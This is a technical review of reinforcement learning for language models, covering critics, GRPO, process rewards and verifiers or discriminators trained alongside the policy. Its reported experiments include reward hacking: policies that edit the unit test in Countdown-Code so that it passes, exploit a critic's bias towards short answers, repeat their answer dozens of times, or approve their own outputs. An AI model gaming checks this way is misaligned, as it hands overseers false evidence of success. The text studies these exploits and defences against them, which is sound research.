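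A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, show that GAN training is a form of actor-critic training in which the actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either that image or a real one, chosen at random, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The critic predicts this reward from the image, which is the same task the discriminator performs.

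The actor can't affect the reward, because chance alone decides which image appears. Every policy therefore has a true value of 0.5, and the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic learns only which image features go with a high reward. If real images have sharper edges, it predicts more reward for sharp edges, and the actor learns to produce them. The reward doesn't rise, so the critic soon lowers its prediction for images like the actor's. The same thing then happens with another feature, which is why the relation becomes adversarial. In ordinary actor-critic training, an action that actually earns more reward keeps its high estimate, and both networks can improve together.

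The match is exact only after some adjustments. The actor must not see the real image, or it could copy it. The critic needs a classification loss instead of the usual squared error, and the actor should learn only when the environment shows the actor's image.

The analogy between GANs and actor-critic methods is weakest on diversity. In an ordinary problem where the policy can observe the full state, some deterministic policy is optimal, so a policy can make the same choice every time it sees a given state without losing reward. A GAN's generator, by contrast, reaches equilibrium when it reproduces the whole distribution of real images. In practice, GANs often collapse onto a few kinds of image, which Pfau and Vinyals compare to poor exploration in actor-critic methods.

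GANs also differ from actor-critic methods in that the GAN game has no later states, so the critic has nothing to bootstrap from. Training the critic on stored past actions helps actor-critic methods, but when Pfau and Vinyals stored past images for the discriminator, the generator failed to learn even simple distributions correctly. The analogy between the two methods fits language models only when the reward comes from a discriminator that keeps learning, because nothing lowers a frozen reward model's scores after the policy exploits them.

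### Why language-model training dropped the critic

PPO's critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO avoids the need for a critic by using the group's average reward as the baseline. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. The reasons they gave were memory, simplicity and the poor quality of critics' estimates.

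The group average, like a critic's first prediction, estimates the reward the policy can expect on that prompt. The average includes the output being scored, so it isn't fully independent of the action. In a group of eight, this shrinks the expected gradient by one-eighth but doesn't change its direction (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. It adds that PPO and even REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, also work unexpectedly well on language models, so GRPO's baseline can't explain all the gains.

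Without a critic, GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a 30-line solution goes wrong at line 20, GRPO penalizes the 19 correct lines before it as much as the bad one. A good critic's predicted reward might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 at line 20, which would show where the error is.

### A critic that started as a reward model

Developers often initialized the critic with a reward model's weights, since both output a number for a piece of text. This shortcut is part of why the critic has a bad reputation. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that it ruins training on problems that need long reasoning.

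A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose a half-written solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly. A critic should predict 0.6, but a reward model may score it 0.1 because it has no conclusion. The score rises as the response grows, so each token appears to bring progress. When GAE uses these scores as value estimates, it adds the false gains together and credits the earliest tokens with the most. The policy then learns to write shorter responses and loses the reasoning it needs.

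Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic alone on responses from a fixed policy, with the final reward as its target. They also set λ to 1 for the critic, so that the final reward reached the early tokens at full strength, and kept it at 0.95 for the policy to limit noise. With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.9% on AIME problems in the shorter of two set-ups, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO and 35.8% for GRPO.

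*VAPO* built on this method and reached 60% on AIME 2024, ten points more than DAPO, a strong critic-free method, reached from the same starting model. Without the critic's pretraining, the score was 11%. VAPO also made λ depend on the length of the response, because a fixed value that suits short responses makes long ones depend almost entirely on the critic. Removing this feature lowered the score to 45%. The critic doesn't account for all of the lead over DAPO, since VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which added about six points.

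Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Critic* that large policy updates cause much of the instability that people blame on critics. In their experiments, 23 of the 29 runs that took several optimization steps on each batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that took only one. The runs also differed in their rewards, batch sizes and starting models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

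### When a critic is worth its cost

Most of these studies compare methods at a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A critic reduces noise but may add bias. A larger batch averages away the noise but not the bias, so the team expected critics to help most when batches are small.

They describe each method by two numbers. Its alignment, c, is the cosine similarity between its average gradient and the true one, where 1 means the same direction. Its noise scale, ν, is the variance of its gradient relative to the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B outputs, the expected similarity to the true gradient is about

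c / √(1 + ν/B).

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 outputs per batch, the gradient's similarity to the true gradient is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 outputs, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two methods are equal at 1,500 outputs. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.015 or less in simulated control tasks, where the researchers could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories.

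The language-model results followed the same pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 outputs, but GRPO tied or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a model issued commands in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

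The critic adds computation, and it reduced total computing time only in the smaller runs. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 using about a quarter of the computing time. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and each kind of task used only one starting model.

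PPO stayed competitive with GRPO at large batch sizes when bootstrapping was light, but GRPO usually overtook it when bootstrapping was heavy. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline did almost exactly as well as a lightly bootstrapped one. Much of the critic's benefit therefore came from its use as a baseline, which can't bias the gradient.

### A frozen critic as the reward

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a critic serves as the reward. They trained a critic on 563,200 automatically checked maths answers until it could predict well whether an answer would be correct. They then froze it and used its final prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model, without checking any answers during this stage.

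Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. This bias would matter little in a baseline, but in an early run the policy exploited it by shortening its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

Correcting the scores for length delayed the failure. With the strongest correction tested on continuous scores, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained with real answer checks, then fell to 16.2%. By then, a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. The 29.2% is the best of many evaluations on only 30 problems, but accuracy later declined with every version of the continuous reward.

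Turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward prevented the collapse, because the policy gained nothing by pushing a score further above the cut-off. Three runs with this reward stayed stable for more than 300 steps. One of the resulting models averaged 41.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for the model trained with real checks. The share of answers that the critic accepted still exceeded the true success rate, and the gap grew slowly from about one point to about five. The critic's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones did not decline significantly, so the fixed cut-off probably caused this growth.

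### Rewards for individual steps

Process reward models, which score each step of an answer, have features of both a reward and a value estimate. Human annotators can judge whether each step is correct, but that is expensive. Automated methods instead sample several completions from a partial answer and count how many reach a correct final answer. The resulting score, like a critic's prediction, estimates a policy's chance of success from that point, but training then uses it as a reward.

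Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, explain why this can go wrong. Suppose a strong model solves a problem 90% of the time, even when the answer so far only restates the question. If each step's reward is that chance of success, ten restatements earn 9 points. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on such scores from strong models, the policies learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

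One proposal is to reward progress, meaning the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. A step that only restates earlier ones then earns nothing. If the estimates of these chances are exact, the rewards for a whole answer add up to its final result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the chance of success at the start, so padding can't raise the total.

The progress estimates have to come from a policy other than the one being trained, called the *prover*. The policy gradient already credits each step with the progress it makes under the current policy, so adding that quantity again changes only the gradient's size. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere, so every step appears to make no progress.

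One way to build a prover of moderate strength is to give the policy K attempts and keep the best. If the policy's chance of success from a given point is Q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose two possible steps leave the policy with chances of 20% and 40%. With four attempts, the prover's chances are 59% and 87%, so the gap between the steps widens from 20 points to 28. With 32 attempts, both chances exceed 99.9% and the gap almost disappears.

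Setlur and colleagues trained *process advantage verifiers* to predict progress under a prover and added the verifiers' scores to the outcome reward. Compared with training on the outcome reward alone, policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters became more than 7% more accurate and needed five to six times fewer samples. The best prover for both was the original 2-billion-parameter model, although both policies soon outperformed it.

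Like a critic, such a verifier learns from observed outcomes to predict future success. But it stays frozen and predicts another policy's success, so the rewards the current policy receives don't correct it. A policy could therefore exploit it like any other frozen reward, though the outcome reward limits how much the policy can gain by ignoring the real task.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, reward only correct final answers, not individual steps. They argue that a single number can't distinguish one kind of mistake from another, so their verifier writes a comment on each step. The policy then retries the problem from points up to the first error, with the comments in its prompt. If a mistaken comment makes every retry fail, the policy learns nothing from those retries. The comments affect which answers the policy samples, but they can't make a wrong answer earn a reward.

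### Effects on exploration and diversity

A pure baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so it can't change which outputs the average update favours. It can still affect diversity by changing how noisy the updates are. In Wang, Shen and colleagues' path-finding experiment, training without a baseline gradually eliminated all but one path for each pair of endpoints.

The measurements from language models are mixed. *VAPO* reports that its policy's entropy fell below DAPO's late in training, which may hinder exploration but did little harm to accuracy. In the longer of Yuan and colleagues' two set-ups, the repaired critic beat GRPO on AIME 2024 by 9.9 points at pass@1 but by 3.3 points, or one problem, at pass@32. In the shorter set-up, its lead at pass@32 was 13.6 points. Better critics didn't reduce coverage relative to GRPO in these tests, but neither study isolates the critic's effect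 on diversity.

The frozen critic's effect on variety depends on the measure. With the yes-or-no reward, the policy's entropy fell from 0.32 to about 0.21, compared with 0.25 under real answer checks. But its average pass@8 on AIME 2026 late in training was higher, at 37.2% against 34.4%. In a separate test with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 40% of the problems, while the policy trained with real checks solved 50%, or three more problems.

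Step rewards have the clearest evidence of a benefit. Setlur and colleagues found that their 2-billion-parameter policy trained with step rewards had a pass@N more than 7% higher than that of a policy trained on outcomes alone, at every number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only policy did worse than the supervised model did before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found the same loss of coverage with RLVR.

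This is likely because an outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed answer, including the good ones. A progress reward can reinforce a promising first step even when the answer later goes wrong, so the policy keeps more ways of starting a problem. With verifier-guided search, the policy also solved, in 16 or 32 attempts, many problems that the supervised model had failed to solve in 256.

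## What changes when the verifier keeps learning alongside the policy?

A co-trained verifier, unlike a frozen reward model, learns from the policy's new outputs, so an exploit can stop earning a high reward once the verifier has seen enough examples of it. If the verifier is a discriminator, the reward also falls for anything the policy does more often than people do, which counteracts the loss of diversity. However, training is less stable and can fail in some ways that it doesn't with a fixed reward.

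### How a discriminator can favour variety

A discriminator, D, sees equal numbers of human demonstrations and policy outputs and learns to predict the probability that a given output is a demonstration. Suppose a feature appears in a share ρ of the human outputs and a share π of the policy's. For an output with that feature, the most accurate prediction is

D = ρ / (ρ + π).

Suppose 10 of 100 human stories and 50 of 100 policy stories have an ominous tone. D is then 10/60, or about 0.17, for ominous stories and 90/140, or about 0.64, for the others. If D is the reward, a story that isn't ominous scores almost four times as high as an ominous one, so training makes ominous stories rarer.

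A discriminator frozen at this point would keep giving ominous stories a lower reward than others until the policy stopped writing them. One that keeps learning gives them a higher reward if the policy starts writing too few. When only 2% of the policy's stories are ominous, D is 0.83 for those stories and 0.48 for the others. At 10%, D is 0.5 for both, and the policy gains nothing by changing.

Training the discriminator alongside the policy protects only features that the discriminator can detect, in outputs that the policy still samples. If the policy never writes an ominous story, the discriminator would score such a story 1, but the policy never receives that reward. The training reward also stops indicating progress, because a policy that matches people perfectly gets 0.5, and so does a poor policy whose discriminator has learned nothing.

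### The reward function determines what the policy matches

Training the verifier alongside the policy is an approach from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's behaviour instead of from a given reward. Ho and Ermon described it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016), which uses a discriminator like the one in GANs. The discriminator scores state-action pairs, and the policy receives more reward as its pairs become harder to distinguish from the expert's.

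With an optimal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, with an added entropy bonus. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. *An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval* (2021) describes it as including both forward and reverse KL. Other rewards lead to other divergences. AIRL, a related method, minimises a KL divergence, according to *Latent Policies for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022).

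*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) derives the divergence that corresponds to each of four rewards. With the best discriminator, each reward depends only on the ratio r = ρ/π. The table shows the value of each reward for a feature that the policy uses five times as often as people do, one that it uses equally often, and one that it uses a hundredth as often.

| Reward | Overused (r = 0.2) | Matched (r = 1) | Underused (r = 100) | Divergence |
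|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D / (1 − D)) | −1.61 | 0 | 4.61 | reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.18 | 0.69 | 4.62 | one half of Jensen-Shannon |
| √(D / (1 − D)) | 0.45 | 1 | 10 | squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Vincze-Le Cam |

*Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives GAIL's reward as −log(1 − D). The square-root reward most strongly encourages the policy to cover every mode because it is so large for neglected features, but its size also makes the updates noisier.

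Damani and colleagues use D itself, which never exceeds 1. The policy's average reward is then

½ − ¼ Σ (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π),

where the sum runs over the possible features. In the example of ominous stories, this comes to 0.40, against 0.5 for a perfect match. A policy that never wrote an ominous story would still average 0.47, so this reward only weakly discourages dropping a less common mode.

The logarithm in the table's top row is a problem when a developer combines it with a pass-or-fail check that gives failing outputs zero. The logarithm averages −0.51 in the same example, so the policy would get a higher reward by failing the check.

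### Adding a discriminator to a task reward

VARL, a method from Damani and colleagues, multiplies the result of a task check (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) by D, the discriminator's score for how closely an output resembles the demonstrations. Resemblance therefore counts only for outputs that pass. The policy and the discriminator start as copies of the same model. The discriminator trains only on policy outputs that pass the check, since its score doesn't affect the reward for outputs that fail.

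The developer also decides what information the discriminator receives. For bug fixing, it received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the policy's reasoning. The data came from programming competitions. There were 22,000 faulty programs for training, each with a human fix, and 500 for testing.

VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the unit tests alone. But the policy trained only on the tests tended to rewrite whole programs, even though it was prompted not to, while the policy trained with VARL made edits about as small as people's.

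One faulty program used the wrong symbol for powers and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. A model that had only imitated human fixes corrected the powers but missed the sorting mistake. The policy trained on tests replaced the program with a different method, which was also wrong. VARL's policy corrected both mistakes and left the rest almost unchanged.

For stories, Damani and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate human responses to Reddit writing prompts. The baseline's reward came from a frozen language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one. They call this baseline RLVR, although no program can check whether a story is good. The experiment therefore compares a frozen learned reward with the same reward multiplied by a co-trained discriminator, and does not test fixed metrics.

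Training with the frozen judge alone narrowed the stories considerably. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Adding the discriminator made the stories' features more varied and kept them closer to the human distribution. GPT-5.5 measured their win rate against human stories, which rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate with the judge alone.

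The gain in variety may be smaller than it looks. The discriminator read short summaries of each story's plot, tone and style, and the evaluation measured many of the same features. Damani and colleagues also measured variety over 200 stories, the same as the number of test prompts, so the results probably show variety across prompts rather than among stories for the same prompt.

### An exploit that stopped paying

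Countdown-Code tests exploitation directly. The policy must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return two files, its solution and the unchanged test. The training reward runs the solution against the returned test, so the policy can pass by editing the test. The true reward uses the original test.

Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this task, with demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini. Training on the flawed reward alone led the policy to stop doing the arithmetic and edit the test instead. The gap between the training reward and the true reward stayed above 96% with KL penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. With the discriminator, the gap was 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with the original test as the reward.

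Cheating began to spread around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once the policy cheated often, the discriminator learned to recognise edited tests as coming from the policy. The reward for edited tests then dropped towards zero.

Multiplying the two rewards was important here because, if they are added, an output that passes an edited test still earns 1 for passing, however low D is. The additive version did much worse on Countdown-Code but about as well on bug fixing, where both rewards favoured similar outputs.

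The final rate of cheating is surprisingly low, given that 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. By the formula for D, a policy that cheated less often than the demonstrations should earn more for cheating than for an honest solution. This may be because half of the policy outputs used to train the discriminator came from a store of outputs from the whole run. If 30% of the stored outputs were cheats and the current policy never cheated, cheats would still make up 15% of the policy outputs used in training, and D would be 0.40 for a cheat and 0.51 for an honest solution. Another possible explanation is that the policy's edits looked different from o4-mini's.

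The comparison with KL penalties has a weakness, since the strongest penalty was only 0.01, far below what Coste and colleagues needed with a single reward model. Damani and colleagues also point out that a KL penalty adds up differences token by token, and that a cheating answer can reuse most of an honest answer's tokens.

A discriminator can discourage an exploit only if the exploit is rare in the demonstrations and visible in the discriminator's input. It also needs to be combined with the task check. When Damani and colleagues trained policies on the discriminator alone, accuracy barely improved in bug fixing or Countdown-Code, and the win rate for stories rose only slightly. The discriminator could learn from the demonstrations that human edits are small, but learning what makes them correct was much harder.

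### Replacing the task check with a critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, got much better results without a task check. Their method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it answers a question. As the critic, it sees that answer beside an expert's, without labels, and reasons about which is the expert's. (This critic is a discriminator that supplies the reward, unlike the critic in PPO.)

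The critic can also declare a tie. In mathematics, it earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. A tie therefore earns more on average unless the critic has more than a 55% chance of picking correctly. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.

Ties matter most when the policy becomes good. If its answers were as good as the expert's, a critic that couldn't declare a tie would have to guess, and the policy's rewards would be random. With ties, the policy can get a steady reward of 0.6.

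Comparing answers also makes judging easier. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding problem for which a model wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When the model scored the solutions one at a time, it gave 12 of them full marks and chose one that was too slow. When it compared them in pairs, it chose a correct one.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a version of Countdown in which the policy has to make 24 from four numbers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 54.4% when trained with RARO, 40.7% when trained to imitate the expert answers, and 57.7% when trained with an exact check. They also tested RARO on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, and on poetry, where GPT-5 compared each poem with a published one.

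| Training | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Exact answer check | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

Training against RARO's critic made the policy more accurate, while training against VARL's discriminator alone did not, probably because the critic had more information. RARO's critic compares the policy's answer with the expert's. In DeepMath, the expert's answer is the reference answer, so the critic always sees the correct answer, though it isn't told which of the two answers it is. If the policy's answer is the same, a tie is the natural verdict. VARL's discriminator judged each bug fix without the human fix for comparison.

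The critic's reasoning was also essential. Without it, the critic chose a tie every time, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.9%, about the same as with imitation. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time and 38.6% when the tie option was removed.

Even the full version of the critic was far from an exact check. It declared ties about 70% of the time, but the policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so many of the ties probably involved wrong answers.

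These results measure accuracy and judged quality, so they don't show whether RARO preserves variety. One indirect sign that it does is that the 7B model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4% when the critic chose among 16 of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament. Accuracy could rise this way only if the answers still differed.

Training with RARO takes longer than training with an exact check. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and the policy needed more steps because the critic first had to learn to judge answers.

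### Superficial cues and endless cycles

A discriminator can use any difference between the policy's outputs and the demonstrations, including trivial ones. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, and the judge's scores were lower. Using summaries removed this cue, but it also meant that the discriminator could not detect when the policy got worse in ways the summaries omit.

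The policy can also cycle between exploits, dropping one when the verifier learns to detect it and returning to it once the verifier can no longer detect it. RARO guards against this by taking half of its critic's training examples from a store of all earlier answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie, and the policy stopped improving.

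Training on old outputs has a drawback, as it did in Pfau and Vinyals' GANs, because the discriminator learns to penalise habits that the policy has already dropped. RARO and VARL both mix old outputs with new ones, which seems to be a workable compromise.

VARL also trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, then updates it only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below 80%, so that the discriminator doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. Damani and colleagues say that these measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. RARO's rewards also kept oscillating on poetry, although they rose overall.

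### When the policy and the verifier help each other cheat

VARL's two models have opposing goals. A single model rewarded for both jobs can gain by making one of them easier, as Dash and colleagues' policy did when it learned to approve its own responses.

Singh and colleagues trained one model both to write programs and to score pairs of them, using unit tests to supply the true verdicts for both tasks. They found that if both programs in a training pair can be wrong, the model can start writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong and so earn a high reward for verification. They call this the *empty solution loop* and prevent it by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

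The verifier can also avoid large errors by giving every program a score of 0.5, but those scores are useless for choosing between programs. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues reward the verifier only when its score is within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one.

With these safeguards, the model's first-attempt solve rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs, with the same number of samples per problem. Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose verifier was trained on programs written by the starting model. This version did worse on all three benchmarks than the one whose verifier was trained on programs the model wrote during training.

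A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't reliably get better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and its accuracy at judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training it only to judge its own solutions raised that accuracy to 65.7% and made it about as good at solving problems as direct training did, with much shorter reasoning.

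### Learning to verify without an answer key

Some methods have neither an answer key nor demonstrations, so they treat the policy's most common answer as correct. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fails as the answers become less varied. Suppose the right answer is 7 but the most common answer is 5. Each 5 is wrongly rewarded, while any other wrong answer, such as 9, correctly earns zero. If 40% of the answers are 5 and the rest are other wrong numbers, 60% of the rewards are right. If training raises the share of 5s to 90%, only 10% of the rewards are right. With TTRL, an established method of this kind, reward accuracy fell from nearly 95% to about 80%.

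CoVerRL adds a verifier, which is the same model as the policy. The verifier checks the reasoning behind the most common answer, and training skips the question if most checks fail. To train the verifier, CoVerRL treats solutions with the most common answer as correct and a solution with the rarest answer as wrong. These labels contain errors, but the verifier still improved with them, and the rewards stayed more than 90% accurate.

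When the verifier kept learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 69.0% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt, compared with 65.1% under TTRL and 64.6% when Pan and colleagues froze the verifier. The whole gain over TTRL therefore depended on the verifier's learning. Even the trained verifier missed about half of the wrong answers, though it rejected only about 5% of the right ones.

A similar method collapsed in the opposite direction from Dash and colleagues' policy. Its verifier learned to reject everything, and the policy's accuracy fell to almost zero. Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to an imbalance between right and wrong examples, which CoVerRL avoids by using equal numbers of each. But the failed method also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

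### Training the verifier against a different opponent

A verifier can also learn from an opponent that isn't the policy. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a generator takes correct steps from mathematics solutions and tries to introduce errors that a process reward model will miss. The generator receives 1 for an error the reward model misses, 0 for one it detects, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the step is correct by comparing it with the reference solution.

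The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a simple average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. Without an entropy bonus to encourage variety in both models, the finished reward model was less useful, and a model that used it to choose its steps was about four points less accurate.

A 12-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO and the finished reward model scored 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer and 83.0% with the strongest earlier process reward model.

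This method avoids the instability of training a policy against a reward that keeps changing, but it protects only against the kinds of errors that the generator produced. The reward model sometimes accepted a theorem applied where its conditions didn't hold, perhaps because the generator rarely made that kind of mistake. A policy that found this weakness could exploit it for the rest of training.

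### Updating in rounds

Developers can also update a reward model between rounds of training, as *DeepSeekMath* did using the policy's new outputs. The reward is easier to optimise because it stays fixed within each round, but the policy can exploit any new error until the next update.

Training on fresh comparisons doesn't always improve the policy. As a baseline for RARO, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, they sampled new answers from the current policy and trained it to prefer the expert's answers. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4% after one round to 32.2% after three. In poetry, the 3B model's score rose from 58.7 to 69.8, while the 7B model's fell from 61.6 to 54.1.

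This baseline tests the effect of new preference pairs, not of a retrained reward model. It always treats the expert's answer as better, even when the policy's answer is equally good, whereas RARO's critic can label such a pair a tie.
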